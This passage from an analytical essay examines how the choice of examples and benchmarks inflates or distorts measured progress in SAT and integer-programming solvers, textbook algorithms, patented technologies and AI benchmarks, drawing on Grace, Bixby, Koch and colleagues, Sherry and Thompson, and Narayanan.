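The other feature is the averaging of ratios. Suppose a problem takes either 10 or 40 seconds, depending on luck, and solvers do not improve. The four equally likely pairs of times from an earlier and a later year give later-to-earlier ratios of 1, 4, 0.25 and 1. Their average is 1.56, so the problem seems to take 56% longer in the later year. Grace points out this bias, which gives too much weight to problems that solvers happened to solve quickly in the earlier year. The geometric mean of the four ratios, which is the fourth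 root of their product, is exactly 1. Researchers who compare commercial solvers generally use the geometric mean.

Regression to the mean may also explain part of the finding that slow problems improve most, since some of them were slow only by chance. Grace's data on random SAT problems seem to fit this explanation. Those problems are new in every competition, so times can be compared only by problem type. Types whose 25th-percentile time (the time for a relatively quick problem of that type) started under one second took 57% longer two years later, while those that started above 100 seconds took 88% less time. The pattern disappears at the 75th percentile.

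The competition also involves selection, because its organizers choose which old problems to reuse. Grace notes that they may keep those they expect to remain suitably difficult. The old problems are also public, so developers could have tuned their solvers to them. Grace doubts that tuning mattered much, because solvers also improved on the random problems, which nobody could have seen beforehand.

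Grace summarizes recent progress in the competitions as 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. This is hard to reconcile with the tables in the same report, which give 19% for the industrial and handcrafted problems and 12% or 29% for the random ones, depending on the percentile. Even 29% is far below the rate in Marques-Silva's example. Choosing striking examples would produce a gap in this direction, but the data cannot show how much of the gap is due to selection.

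The examples chosen in Marques-Silva's later work also do not all show progress. One comparison ran solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine problems, two of which no solver finished. The 2003 solver Minisat finished the other seven. The 2008 solver Picosat took longer than Minisat on four of those, though still less than a second on each.

### Linear programming

The best-known example in linear programming is a single production-planning model, which the mathematician Martin Grötschel presented in a 2009 talk. Advisers to the US president used it in 2010 to argue that algorithms had improved faster than computers. By Grötschel's figures, the time needed to solve it roughly halved every year from 1988 to 2003. Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose the model because of its large speed-up.

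A presentation by Gurobi (2017), which sells a solver of the same name, shows what appears to be the same model. The 1997 version of CPLEX, a rival solver, took 1.5 hours to solve it, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds. The total gain was 43,500-fold.

Bixby reports that CPLEX became about 3,300 times faster on a whole set of linear programs between 1988 and 2004, not counting faster computers. If Grötschel's numbers also leave out hardware, the speedup on the chosen model was 13 times the average for the set. The yearly rates are closer, at about 104% for the chosen model and 66% for the set. This comparison is better than the one for SAT because the software and the period are nearly the same, though Bixby's set was not a random sample of linear programs either.

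Extrapolating from past progress in linear programming would also have predicted far too little improvement in 1985 and too much in 2004. According to Bixby, people in the mid-1980s generally felt that the software had reached its final maturity, but the 3,300-fold gain followed. After 2004, he saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, are less pessimistic about the later years. They ran the best solvers of about 2001 and of 2020 on the same modern computer and found a ninefold speed-up for linear programs, or about 12% a year. They attribute it to many practical refinements and agree that there was little theoretical progress. As far as they knew, no leading solver used graphics processors (GPUs) in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial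 Optimization* (2026) reports that GPUs are now increasingly effective for linear programs, so progress may be speeding up again.

### Mixed integer programming

Grace reports that some solvers for mixed integer programming roughly doubled in speed each year, and that people had called attention to the field because it had improved. This makes the speedup weak evidence about algorithms in general, by Grace's own rule about early choice. The main data come from Bixby, who tested CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007. As Grace describes it, the test used 1,852 real-world problems, which were left from a library of 2,791 after many easy problems, a few very hard ones and some duplicates were removed. Bixby's later article puts the number at 1,892.

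Bixby ran every version on every problem on identical computers, with a limit of 30,000 seconds, and compared each version with the next. Multiplying the gains together gives a factor of over 29,000, or about 90% a year.

Another researcher, Andrea Lodi, compared the same 1991 and 2007 versions of the software directly on 1,734 problems. According to Koch and colleagues, the gain was 67.9-fold, or about 30% a year.

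A small invented example shows how the arithmetic can produce such a gap. Suppose the time limit is 1,000 seconds, and three versions of a solver need these times:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Problem B | Unsolved | Unsolved | 10 seconds |

Bixby's method leaves out problems that neither version in a pair can solve. In an example with two problems, A and B, only version 3 can solve B. From version 1 to version 2, only A counts, and it is solved 10 times faster. From version 2 to version 3, A's time is unchanged and B is solved 100 times faster, using the time limit as version 2's time on B. The geometric mean for this step is also 10-fold, so multiplying the two steps gives a 100-fold gain. Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 10-fold for A and 100-fold for B, a geometric mean of about 32-fold.

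The direct figure is too low if version 1 would have taken much longer than 1,000 seconds to solve B. The multiplied figure may be too low or too high, and would be correct if version 1 would have taken exactly 10,000 seconds. In Lodi's data, the 1991 version solved 15% of the problems within the time limit and the 2007 version solved 67%, so most of the early times are unknown and nobody can recover a true average. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* calls the solver estimates conservative because the time limit makes old versions look faster than they were. This is right for a direct comparison, but may not be when the steps are multiplied.

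The same paper notes that the benchmark's designer, who also did the analysis, was the chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. This doesn't make the measurements wrong. Bixby states the method openly, and it isn't obvious which calculation is best, but someone who wanted to impress an audience would have no reason to choose 67.9 over 29,000.

Koch and colleagues are unusually frank about how much such choices matter. They compared solvers from 2001 and 2020 on 339 integer problems. Both generations could solve 105 of them within a day, and on those the new solvers were about 50 times faster, a gain of 22% a year. When they included problems that the old solvers could not finish, and counted the time limit as the old running time, the speed-up depended on the limit. On the 240 problems of one benchmark set, it was 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with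 a one-day limit. With the one-day limit and a hundredfold penalty for every unfinished problem, it could reach 8,125-fold.

Koch and colleagues therefore prefer to report two numbers, the 50-fold speed-up on problems that both generations can solve and the share of problems that only the new generation can solve. On the same benchmark set, that share was 62% (149 of 240 problems), and the new solvers took less than ten minutes each on 123 of those. They consider these newly solvable problems the more impressive progress, which is not counted in a speed-up figure alone.

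Choosing problems by their past difficulty inflates the gain even more. Koch and colleagues cite Achterberg and Wunderling's comparison of CPLEX versions up to 2012. The average speed-up was 4.7-fold on all 2,928 problems but as much as 78.6-fold on those that had been hard for the old version. In an earlier study by Bixby and others, the gain was about 12-fold overall and 528-fold on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

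Solvers have more room to improve on hard problems, so part of this difference is real, but part is probably luck. Listing a problem's conditions in a different order doesn't change the problem mathematically, but it can change a solver's running time enormously. Koch and colleagues reordered the conditions of each problem ten times and found that the old solvers were more sensitive to the order than the new ones. An old solver may have been very slow on a problem only because the conditions were listed in an unlucky order.

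The test sets tend to contain difficult problems, because people rarely donate a problem that a solver solved immediately. But the sets also leave out many formulations that current solvers could not handle, because companies formulate their problems to suit those solvers. Vendors have also tuned their solvers to the public problems, which makes recent progress look faster than it is for customers.

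Here are the yearly gains in speed for both kinds of programming. The last row is for three leading solvers on a benchmark set that a committee published in 2011.

| Problems measured | Years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: one production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 104% |
| Linear: Bixby's test set | 1988–2004 | 66% |
| Linear: Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 12% |
| Integer: CPLEX, gains between versions multiplied | 1991–2007 | 90% |
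| Integer: CPLEX, oldest and newest version compared directly | 1991–2007 | 30% |
| Integer: Koch and colleagues, problems that both generations solve | 2001–2020 | 22% |
| Integer: public benchmark set of 2011 | 2011–2018 | 16% |

The hand-picked model has the highest rate, and the set that a committee fixed beforehand has nearly the lowest. This fits Grace's warning, but the rows also differ in period and method of calculation, which matter at least as much as selection. The later rates are also lower, which could mean that progress slowed, that people first noticed the field after an unusually good period, or both.

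Employee scheduling, a neighbouring field, has no such impressive series. The University of Nottingham keeps published results on 48 scheduling problems, such as drawing up rotas. Grace found 16 algorithms from nine years, but nobody had tried most of them on most of the problems. The hardware differed, and many researchers had goals other than the best score. Where the record looks flat, there were usually only two results, and the later one was worse. This could mean that progress was slow or that hardly anyone measured it. A reader looking for good long-run data would choose integer programming over scheduling, and would therefore get a higher estimate of progress.

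### How the public test sets chose their problems

Most recent comparisons of integer solvers use MIPLIB, a public library of problems that researchers have updated several times since 1992. Each edition stays fixed, so anyone can later count how many of its problems have been solved. The 2003 edition started with 35 unsolved problems. *MIPLIB 2010*, the paper on the next edition, reports that four of them were still open by the end of 2010. The 2010 edition started with 134 unsolved problems, of which 70 were still open at the end of 2018. The share solved over similar periods fell from 89% to 48%, but this does not show that progress slowed, because the later editors may have picked harder problems.

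Committee members chose the problems for the early editions by hand. MIPLIB's *Selection Methodology* describes a more explicit procedure for the 2017 edition. The organizers collected over 5,000 candidates from new submissions and older editions and recorded features of each, such as its types of variables and conditions. They aimed for a wide range of problems with no type overrepresented. Software grouped similar candidates and then solved a mixed integer program to propose balanced selections. The committee, which included developers of nine solvers, made the final decisions.

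One source of candidate problems had known inclusion probabilities. NEOS, a free online service, had solved more than a million integer problems between 2014 and 2016. Researchers selected those that were written in a particular modelling language and had needed more than five minutes, removed outliers and suspected duplicates, and grouped the remaining 6,531 by problem size and structure. They kept every problem in the smallest groups and randomly drew half of those in medium-sized groups and a tenth of those in large groups. An analyst could therefore reweight the sample to describe typical NEOS problems.

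But this would describe only problems that had passed the five-minute filter. Most of the library was volunteered, and the later selection steps were not random. So the procedure has rules that other people can inspect and produces a varied library, but not a random sample of the problems that companies solve.

The problems in the 2017 edition were also not chosen before the progress that Koch and colleagues used them to measure. They tested solvers from around 2001, whose developers could not have prepared for that edition. The choice of edition may not matter much, however, because they saw no significant difference in speed-up between problems from the 2010 and 2017 editions.

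### When the vendors choose

One episode shows unusually directly how much the choice of problems can affect a comparison of solvers. The mathematician Hans Mittelmann had published independent solver comparisons for about two decades, and vendors liked to quote them in advertisements. According to Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019), Gurobi claimed at the main American operations research conference in 2018 to be 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress, another rival. Gurobi based the claim on 99 problems it had selected itself from the 240 in the new MIPLIB set, using results it had extracted from Mittelmann's log files.

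On all 240 problems, Mittelmann's figures were 1.48 and 2.01 on one computer and 1.35 and 1.90 on another. Gurobi was still the fastest, but the subset made its lead over CPLEX look more than three times as large, 169% instead of 48% at most. Gurobi retracted the claim and apologized, saying it had thought its selection was fair and now realized it was not. If this is accurate, a company with many benchmarking experts unintentionally produced a large selection effect.

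IBM then asked Mittelmann to remove its solver, CPLEX, from all the comparisons, and FICO asked the same for its solver, Xpress. Mittelmann removed Gurobi's results as well. FICO explained that public benchmarks were of limited value to its customers. According to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, Gurobi later took part again but withdrew in August 2024, and another solver, MindOpt, withdrew that December.

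Gurobi gave its own reasons for leaving. It said that many test sets were no longer a suitable size, and that the administrators lacked the resources to check solutions rigorously or detect solvers that developers had tuned too closely to the tests, increasingly with machine learning. These complaints are reasonable for an ageing benchmark. The 2010 edition's set of 87 benchmark problems had already become too easy. In November 2011 Gurobi solved 78 of them on a single processor thread and CPLEX solved 73. By September 2017 both solved all 87.

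The departures damage the public record. If the fastest solver leaves, the best public time gets worse even though no solver has become slower. Departures may also depend on results. Xpress's owner had asked for it to be left out once before, in 2007, after Mittelmann published a comparison with CPLEX, and it returned in 2010 under a new owner. An analyst who averages only the remaining solvers can't assume that the missing ones are similar.

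Much of the testing now happens in private. Gurobi's *How to Benchmark Optimization Solutions the Right Way* advises customers to test solvers on their own problems and warns that vendors' benchmarks often use selective models. It also says that Gurobi tests its solver on over 10,000 models from customers. That collection may represent real use better than MIPLIB does, but outsiders cannot check it, and the company decides which results to publish.

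### Records chosen for their smoothness

People may also choose an example for the pattern of progress it shows. Chess is a favourite example of steady progress in software. Grace found that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Someone who wants to illustrate gradual progress will think of chess and pass over a field in which most of the progress came from one breakthrough. A collection of such examples would make technology in general look more predictable than it is.

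Chess may have a smooth record simply because it interested programmers early and the same scale works for every decade. In image recognition, researchers kept moving on to harder tasks, which broke up the record. People may therefore choose chess as an example for its good data, even if its progress was not unusually steady. It is hard to tell whether they choose it for the data or for the steady progress without a list of fields that someone drew up before looking at their curves. Even chess did not always progress smoothly. On one rating list that Grace examined, virtually all the progress since 2006 seems to have come in a single jump.

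Averaging over many problems also makes progress look smooth. Suppose each of 100 problems is unsolvable until some year and easy from then on, and these years are spread evenly over two decades. The share of solved problems then rises by five percentage points a year, even though no single problem became easier gradually. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* partly attributes the smooth record of commercial solvers to this kind of averaging.

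Even those averages contain large steps. By Bixby's account, CPLEX became more than ten times faster with a single version in 1998, after its developers went through some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had barely used and added as many of the ideas as they could. The steps are larger still on single problems. Koch and colleagues write that a problem is typically unsolvable until a better algorithm solves it, and that its running time falls steadily only after that. Forecasting one particular dangerous capability is like forecasting progress on one such problem, and the smooth average is little help in predicting when the step will come.

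## Surveys of textbook algorithms and of patented technologies

Solvers deal with a few types of problem that companies pay to solve quickly. To find out how fast algorithms or technologies improve in general, researchers need a long list of them compiled for another purpose. One pair of researchers took a list of algorithms from textbooks, and another team took a list of technologies from the US patent system.

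### The claim of 2010

In December 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published *Designing a Digital Future*, a report on federal computing research. One page is headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", referring to the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling every year or two. The council wrote that "in many areas" better algorithms had added far more speed than better processors.

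The advisers' main evidence was Martin Grötschel's estimate that a production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The advisers added one sentence, also based on Grötschel, about a 30,000-fold gain in mixed integer programming. So the claim about "many areas" rested on two closely related types of problem.

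The advisers used numerical algorithms because progress in those could be measured. They wrote that algorithms for speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics planning had also improved a lot, but that this progress was hard to quantify because it was as much a matter of quality as of speed. Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) quotes an article in which the computer scientist Edward Lazowska makes the same point about measurement. Lazowska nevertheless took recent progress in language understanding, speech recognition and computer vision as a sign that the claim held there too, which may have been right but was an impression rather than a measurement.

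### A list from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that linear solvers are a single example and may not be typical. To get a broader sample, they chose 11 subfields that courses at 20 leading computer science departments had in common, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. They then took one widely used textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, except where the subfield was too young to have one, which gave 57 books.

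Sherry and Thompson then listed the problems that the textbook authors considered important enough to discuss, leaving out teaching exercises that no research paper addresses. This gave 113 "families", each containing the algorithms for one problem. For example, the family for sorting a list by comparing its items has 18 algorithms. They traced the history of each family through more than 1,137 research papers.

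Including older textbooks strengthens this design, because a problem that an author singled out in 1965 stays on the list even if nobody has made progress on it since.

Sherry and Thompson measured progress by counting the steps an algorithm needs in the worst case as the problem grows. One of their examples is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the simplest method needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had found methods that needed about n² and then n × log n steps, and in 1982 they found one that needed about n. For a list of a million numbers, going from n³ to n cuts the number of steps by a factor of a trillion. That averages about 93% a year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, but all of the improvement happened in the first five years.

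Three of the 113 algorithm families had formulas too different to compare. Of the other 110, just under half showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In that 14%, the first algorithm typically needed exponentially many steps, so each added item multiplied the work, and a later one needed only a power of n, the number of items. For example, in 1971 Donald Knuth cut the steps needed to find the best way to arrange data in a search tree from exponentially many to about n³, and Hu and Tucker cut them to close to n the same year.

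The results for the remaining families depend heavily on the size of the problem, because a better method saves more work on more data.

| Problem size (n) | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Sherry and Thompson tracked hardware progress from 1978 to 2017 using a standard measure of processor performance. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the paper, puts the total gain at about 50,000-fold, or roughly 32% a year. The median algorithm family improved by more than this only for problem sizes (n) above a trillion.

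The advisers' phrase "in many areas" is therefore fairly accurate for very large problems, but it describes the typical algorithm poorly. Their example improved by about 104% a year through algorithms alone, well above the median algorithm family at any of the three problem sizes. The comparison is loose because Grötschel timed one practical problem, while Sherry and Thompson count worst-case steps.

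An average would be misleading here. If 14% of the families improve by more than 1,000% a year and none gets worse, the mean is at least 140% a year, even though about half the families barely improve. Anyone who picked a few examples could find almost any rate of improvement.

### What the textbook list leaves out

The survey covers only exact algorithms, which are guaranteed to find the right answer to a precisely stated problem. It leaves out approximate methods, heuristics (rules of thumb that usually give a good answer but don't guarantee the best one), and tasks with no exact answer, such as finding the edges of objects in a picture. People now use AI mostly for tasks of this last kind, so the survey has little direct bearing on AI capabilities.

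Leaving out heuristics probably makes progress look slower than it was. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and exact methods take exponentially many steps. Sherry and Thompson don't count replacing one exponential method with a better one as an improvement, because both are still too slow for large problems. But a delivery company may get much better routes each decade from approximate methods. Sherry and Thompson suggest that hardware and approximate methods would be the main sources of improvement for algorithm families without progress.

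The same gap makes the trend over time harder to interpret. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already have been as good as mathematics allows, or the easy discoveries may have run out. But researchers may also have moved to approximate methods, in which case some of the progress was in work the survey does not cover.

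The method also doesn't count other kinds of progress, such as using less memory or spreading the same work over many processors. And because it ignores constant factors, it would count an algorithm as progress if its number of steps grows more slowly in theory, even if the algorithm is too cumbersome to use. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of families in which they could reconstruct the full number of steps, and found that ignoring constant factors made almost no difference. They warn that it may matter more in the other families, and give the fastest known methods for multiplying matrices as an example of the problem.

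The list leaves out problems that textbooks don't cover. Textbook authors may favour problems with elegant solutions, which are often large improvements on the obvious method, and that would make the list overstate algorithmic progress. The earlier draft had 128 families instead of 113. Its medians were the same, and 17%, 30% and 45% of its families improved faster than hardware, so the results do not depend much on how the problems are grouped. However, both versions used the same 57 textbooks, so their agreement can't show what happened to problems outside them.

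### From 30 technologies to 1,757

Patents offer a much wider list of technologies, because inventors file them in almost every field, but they do not record how well a technology performs. In *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, Triulzi and Magee (2020) collect the long performance records that their group and others had found, from hard disks to hybrid corn. The patents for these 30 technologies make up about a tenth of the US patents granted between 1976 and 2015.

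Singh and colleagues estimated rates for nearly all the rest. The method has five steps:

1. **Find patents that share two classifications.** Patent offices file inventions under both US and international classes. The researchers take the patents that fall into a particular US class and also into a particular international class. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, give the example of milling machines, which are the overlap of US class 409 and international class B23C. The patents in an overlap should serve the same function and draw on the same scientific knowledge, which makes them one "domain".
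2. **Cover the whole patent system this way.** The result is 1,757 domains that contain about 97% of US patents.
3. **Measure the centrality of the patents that each domain builds on.** Every patent cites earlier ones, so patents form a network. A patent is central if many chains of citations run through it. For each patent in a domain, the researchers average the centrality of the patents it cites.
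4. **Make the numbers comparable.** They compare each value with what 1,000 randomized versions of the network would give, and then rank the patent among those filed in the same year.
5. **Turn the domain's average rank into a yearly rate.** They do this with a statistical relation fitted to the technologies whose rates are known.

*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) compares several predictors by repeatedly fitting each one to some of the technologies and testing it on others. The centrality of cited patents was the most reliable predictor, and it accounts for 64% of the variance in the measured improvement rates.

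The estimated improvement rates for the 1,757 domains average 19.19% a year. They range from about 2% for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to about 229% for a domain in network management. Most domains (82.7%) improve by less than 25% a year. Only 201, or 11%, improve faster than integrated chips, and 106 of those are in computing and communications.

If researchers tend to measure fast technologies, the 30 with records should be faster than the 1,757. A simple comparison would mix up two things, because the 30 have measured rates and the full set has estimated ones. Fortunately Triulzi and Magee also list what the patent method gives for each of the 30. These are the averages and shares that follow from their figures:

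| | 30 technologies, measured | The same 30, estimated from patents | All 1,757 domains, estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate per year | 21.7% | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Median rate per year | 14.8% | 18.2% | Under 12.5% |
| Share improving by less than 25% a year | 60% | 67% | 83% |

The right-hand columns use the same method, so they give the fairer comparison. The mean drops by five points when the list widens, but this is weak evidence because rates vary so much that the mean of 30 randomly drawn domains would often be off by about as much. The median is more informative. More than 60% of all domains have an estimated rate below 12.5%, but only 12 of the 30 measured technologies do. A random draw would include so few slow domains only about one time in fifty.

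The measured technologies seem to improve faster than technologies in general, mainly because slow ones are missing. The effect is much smaller than it would be if a technology's chance of being measured were proportional to its rate of improvement. The mean rate of the measured technologies would then be about 55% instead of 24%.

### How far to trust the estimates

All 1,757 rates depend on a relation fitted to the same few technologies, which may not be representative. Triulzi and Magee explain that their colleagues looked for long records from credible sources and used as many technologies as they could find. If, among technologies with equally central patents, people are more likely to keep records of those improving faster, the fitted relation would overestimate the rate at every level of centrality, and the mean of 19.19% would be too high. The patent method can correct for measured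 technologies building on unusually central patents, but not for other reasons why people measured them.

The records may also favour steady progress. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014; journal version 2016), Magee, Basnet and colleagues examined 28 of the 30 technologies and found that exponential growth fitted each one well. This may be a general law of technology, but the group calculated the rates only from record-breaking results, so a technology that got worse for a decade would show no decline. A technology with an erratic history is also less likely to leave a long, consistent data series.

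Estimates for single technologies can be far off. Nine of the 30 differ from the measured rate by more than a factor of two:

| Technology | Measured rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic computation | 33.0% | 102.0% |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 12.4% |
| Permanent magnets | 4.8% | 17.9% |
| Hybrid corn | 1.2% | 4.8% |

These errors are for the same technologies used to fit the relation, and the errors for other technologies would probably be larger. The estimate is also too high for each of the eight technologies with the lowest measured rates. If that holds in general, the many slow domains in the patent system are even slower than the survey suggests.

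The fastest estimates are harder to judge. Singh told MIT News that in some large fields, including software and clinical medicine, people have rarely if ever measured performance over long periods. The highest measured rate among the 30 is 65%, for optical communication, so an estimate of 229% is far above any rate the researchers could check. The threefold overestimate for electronic computation suggests caution, but the method underestimates optical and wireless communication, so it does not overestimate all computer-related technologies.

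If the estimates for software are even roughly right, records are missing for some of the fastest technologies as well as many slow ones, so the median comes out too high and the top of the range too low. The journal version of the survey, *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), calls its rates "predictions", where the earlier version called them "estimates". "Predictions" seems the better word, since nobody has yet measured most of the rates.

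### A second set of measured technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) instead uses the costs of 53 technologies over time. Farmer and Lafond chose unit cost because they had data for it and could compare it across technologies, so availability shaped this set too. One advantage of using costs is that they can rise as well as fall.

Apparent progress in energy depends on which technology is examined. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, close to the 9.5% that Triulzi and Magee report for solar power. Someone illustrating progress in energy would choose solar panels, and that choice would hide the two technologies that did not improve. Farmer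 and Lafond also note that most technologies that researchers have examined improve much more slowly than Moore's law.

Their main purpose was to test forecasts. For each technology, they set aside the later data, extended the earlier trend, and compared the result with what happened. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The method also gives a range of outcomes. For example, a 2013 forecast gave about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

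*Metric selection bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that writers who see technological stagnation often rely on Moore's law, a measure that became famous because chips had improved so much. A measure chosen for past success is likely to look disappointing later, even if technology as a whole has not slowed. Its hypothetical example is economists 40 years from now citing the flat price of solar power as a sign of decline. Farmer and Lafond's tests give some reassurance about this regression to the mean. They suggest that how fast a technology improves is not mostly luck, so its own record remains useful for forecasting it, but applying the record of solar panels to nuclear power would still have failed completely.

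### Where computing stands

The same caution applies to using the average technology as a guide to AI. Eight of Triulzi and Magee's 30 technologies compute, store or transmit information, and their measured improvement rates average 38% a year, compared with 16% for the other 22. In the patent survey, too, computing and communications account for more than half of the domains that improve faster than integrated chips. A forecaster who cut an AI forecast to match the typical technology, which improves by less than 12.5% a year, would probably make it much too low.

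Using the 38% rate instead would not solve the problem, because these rates describe single quantities, such as transistors per chip or data sent per dollar, and there is no obvious way to convert them into progress at negotiating or designing an experiment. The rates also range from 14% to 65% across the eight technologies.

A fast-moving field can contain areas that barely advance. Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families all belong to computer science, and hardware became about 50,000 times faster while they were developing, yet nearly half of them saw little or no algorithmic improvement. AI could likewise be one of the fastest-moving technologies and still contain many capabilities that hardly improve.

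## How a task becomes a tracked AI benchmark, and how it stops being one

Sherry and Thompson took their algorithms from textbooks, but few AI benchmarks come from a list compiled for another purpose. The tests that forecasters use are those left after researchers, companies and testing firms have each made choices for their own reasons. Each stage adds some tasks to the record and removes others, but the stages do not all change the measured rate of progress in the same direction.

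| Stage | Mostly kept | Mostly dropped | Likely effect on measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Tasks that people can do and AI nearly can | Tasks that are trivial or look hopeless | Too fast |
| Writing a test | Tasks with answers that a program can check | Tasks that need judgement or a long wait | Too fast |
| Setting the difficulty | Questions that current models fail | Questions they already answer | Too fast at first, too slow later |
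| Adoption and reporting | A few tests, mostly of mathematics, science and programming | Most other tests | Probably too fast |
| Leaderboards | The best of several private versions of a model | The other versions | Scores too high; trend affected only if the practice grows |
| Retirement | New and harder tests | Tests that the best models pass | Too slow, or no trend at all |

### Which problems researchers take up

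In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox and often turn it into a general rule that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. If the rule were true, forecasters could easily use it to predict, for example, that AI would automate scientific research before it learned to fold clothes.

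The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the rule. On Narayanan's account it has no predictive power and mainly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. The essay sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

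Researchers rarely discuss image brightness, because the problem is dull, or predicting stock prices, because there is essentially no progress to discuss. They are interested in soccer because people can play it, which shows that the skill is possible, and in web search because it is so useful that companies keep paying to improve it.

This neglect could create the paradox even if difficulty for people and difficulty for AI were unrelated. Suppose each of the four groups contains 250 tasks, so that there is no correlation between the two. If researchers discuss 80% of the tasks like soccer and web search but only 10% of the others, they discuss 400 tasks that fit the paradox and 50 that don't. Among the tasks they discuss, the correlation is −0.78.

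Because of the same neglect, the record of progress omits two kinds of task on which AI's performance is flat: those it mastered long ago and those on which it is getting nowhere. This makes progress look faster than it is. But the record also misses any task that looked hopeless until AI began to succeed at it. In January 2026, Narayanan's examples of hopeless tasks included undeciphered ancient scripts. By that autumn, people were using AI to solve historical ciphers, a related problem that few researchers had worked on.

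Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) predates Narayanan's essay but is the best reply to it. It argues that the paradox has a cause and uses it to make predictions. The human genome contains far too little information to specify the brain's connections, so evolution must have shaped how the brain learns rather than what it knows. Evolution had the most time and the strongest pressure to refine the learning of skills that are both ancient and vital, such as seeing and moving. Erdil thinks people call these skills easy because nearly everyone is good at them, and people judge difficulty by how far the best performers stand above the rest.

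This leads to a testable prediction that the more the best people outperform typical people with the same training at a task, the earlier AI should automate it. In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

The prediction about mathematics has done well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The paper's own benchmark consists of questions that people find simple, and 73% of the wrong answers on it involve visual perception. The team deliberately looked for questions on which a leading model's failure would be surprising, which belong in the same corner of the table as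 soccer, so the result supports Moravec less than it appears to.

Two other benchmarks allow a direct comparison of human and AI difficulty, and they show how much the result depends on the mix of tasks. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) used 100 puzzles from several families, including arithmetic, mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. The researchers measured difficulty for people by how long they took to find a correct answer, and for models by how much text they generated while reasoning.

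Within a puzzle family, the puzzles that were harder for people were generally harder for models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. The paradox would therefore have appeared in a study that used only arithmetic and mazes, but not in one that used only Sudoku.

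*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, provides contrary evidence. AI agents did badly on 76% of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, compared with 44% of those that would take less than half an hour. Only 11% of the quick tasks were easy for the agents. The paper attributes the difficulty of these quick tasks to their demands on perception and interaction. Selection may also contribute, because benchmark builders have little reason to include tasks that agents already do well.

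Narayanan's test requires a sample of tasks that nobody chose because AI researchers find them interesting. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) starts from such a list, the roughly 19,000 job tasks in a US Department of Labor database. Three AI models rated the tasks on features taken from Erdil's theory, such as how much human performance varies and how much training data exists. Management, science and engineering scored as the most automatable, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

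This solves the sampling problem, but someone would still have to draw tasks from the list and measure how well AI does them. The ratings apply Erdil's theory to each task, so their agreement with Erdil's predictions is not evidence for the theory.

Narayanan is right that the general rule lacks a fair test, and the negative correlation researchers see is probably exaggerated. The narrower observation about perception and movement may still be correct, since it doesn't depend on what happens with stock prices.

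### Which tasks a program can score

Once researchers take up a problem, they need a way to grade the answers. Many tasks, such as solving a Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet, but finding out whether it benefits people in general takes years.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei, an AI researcher, breaks verifiability into five properties:

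- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** a check takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
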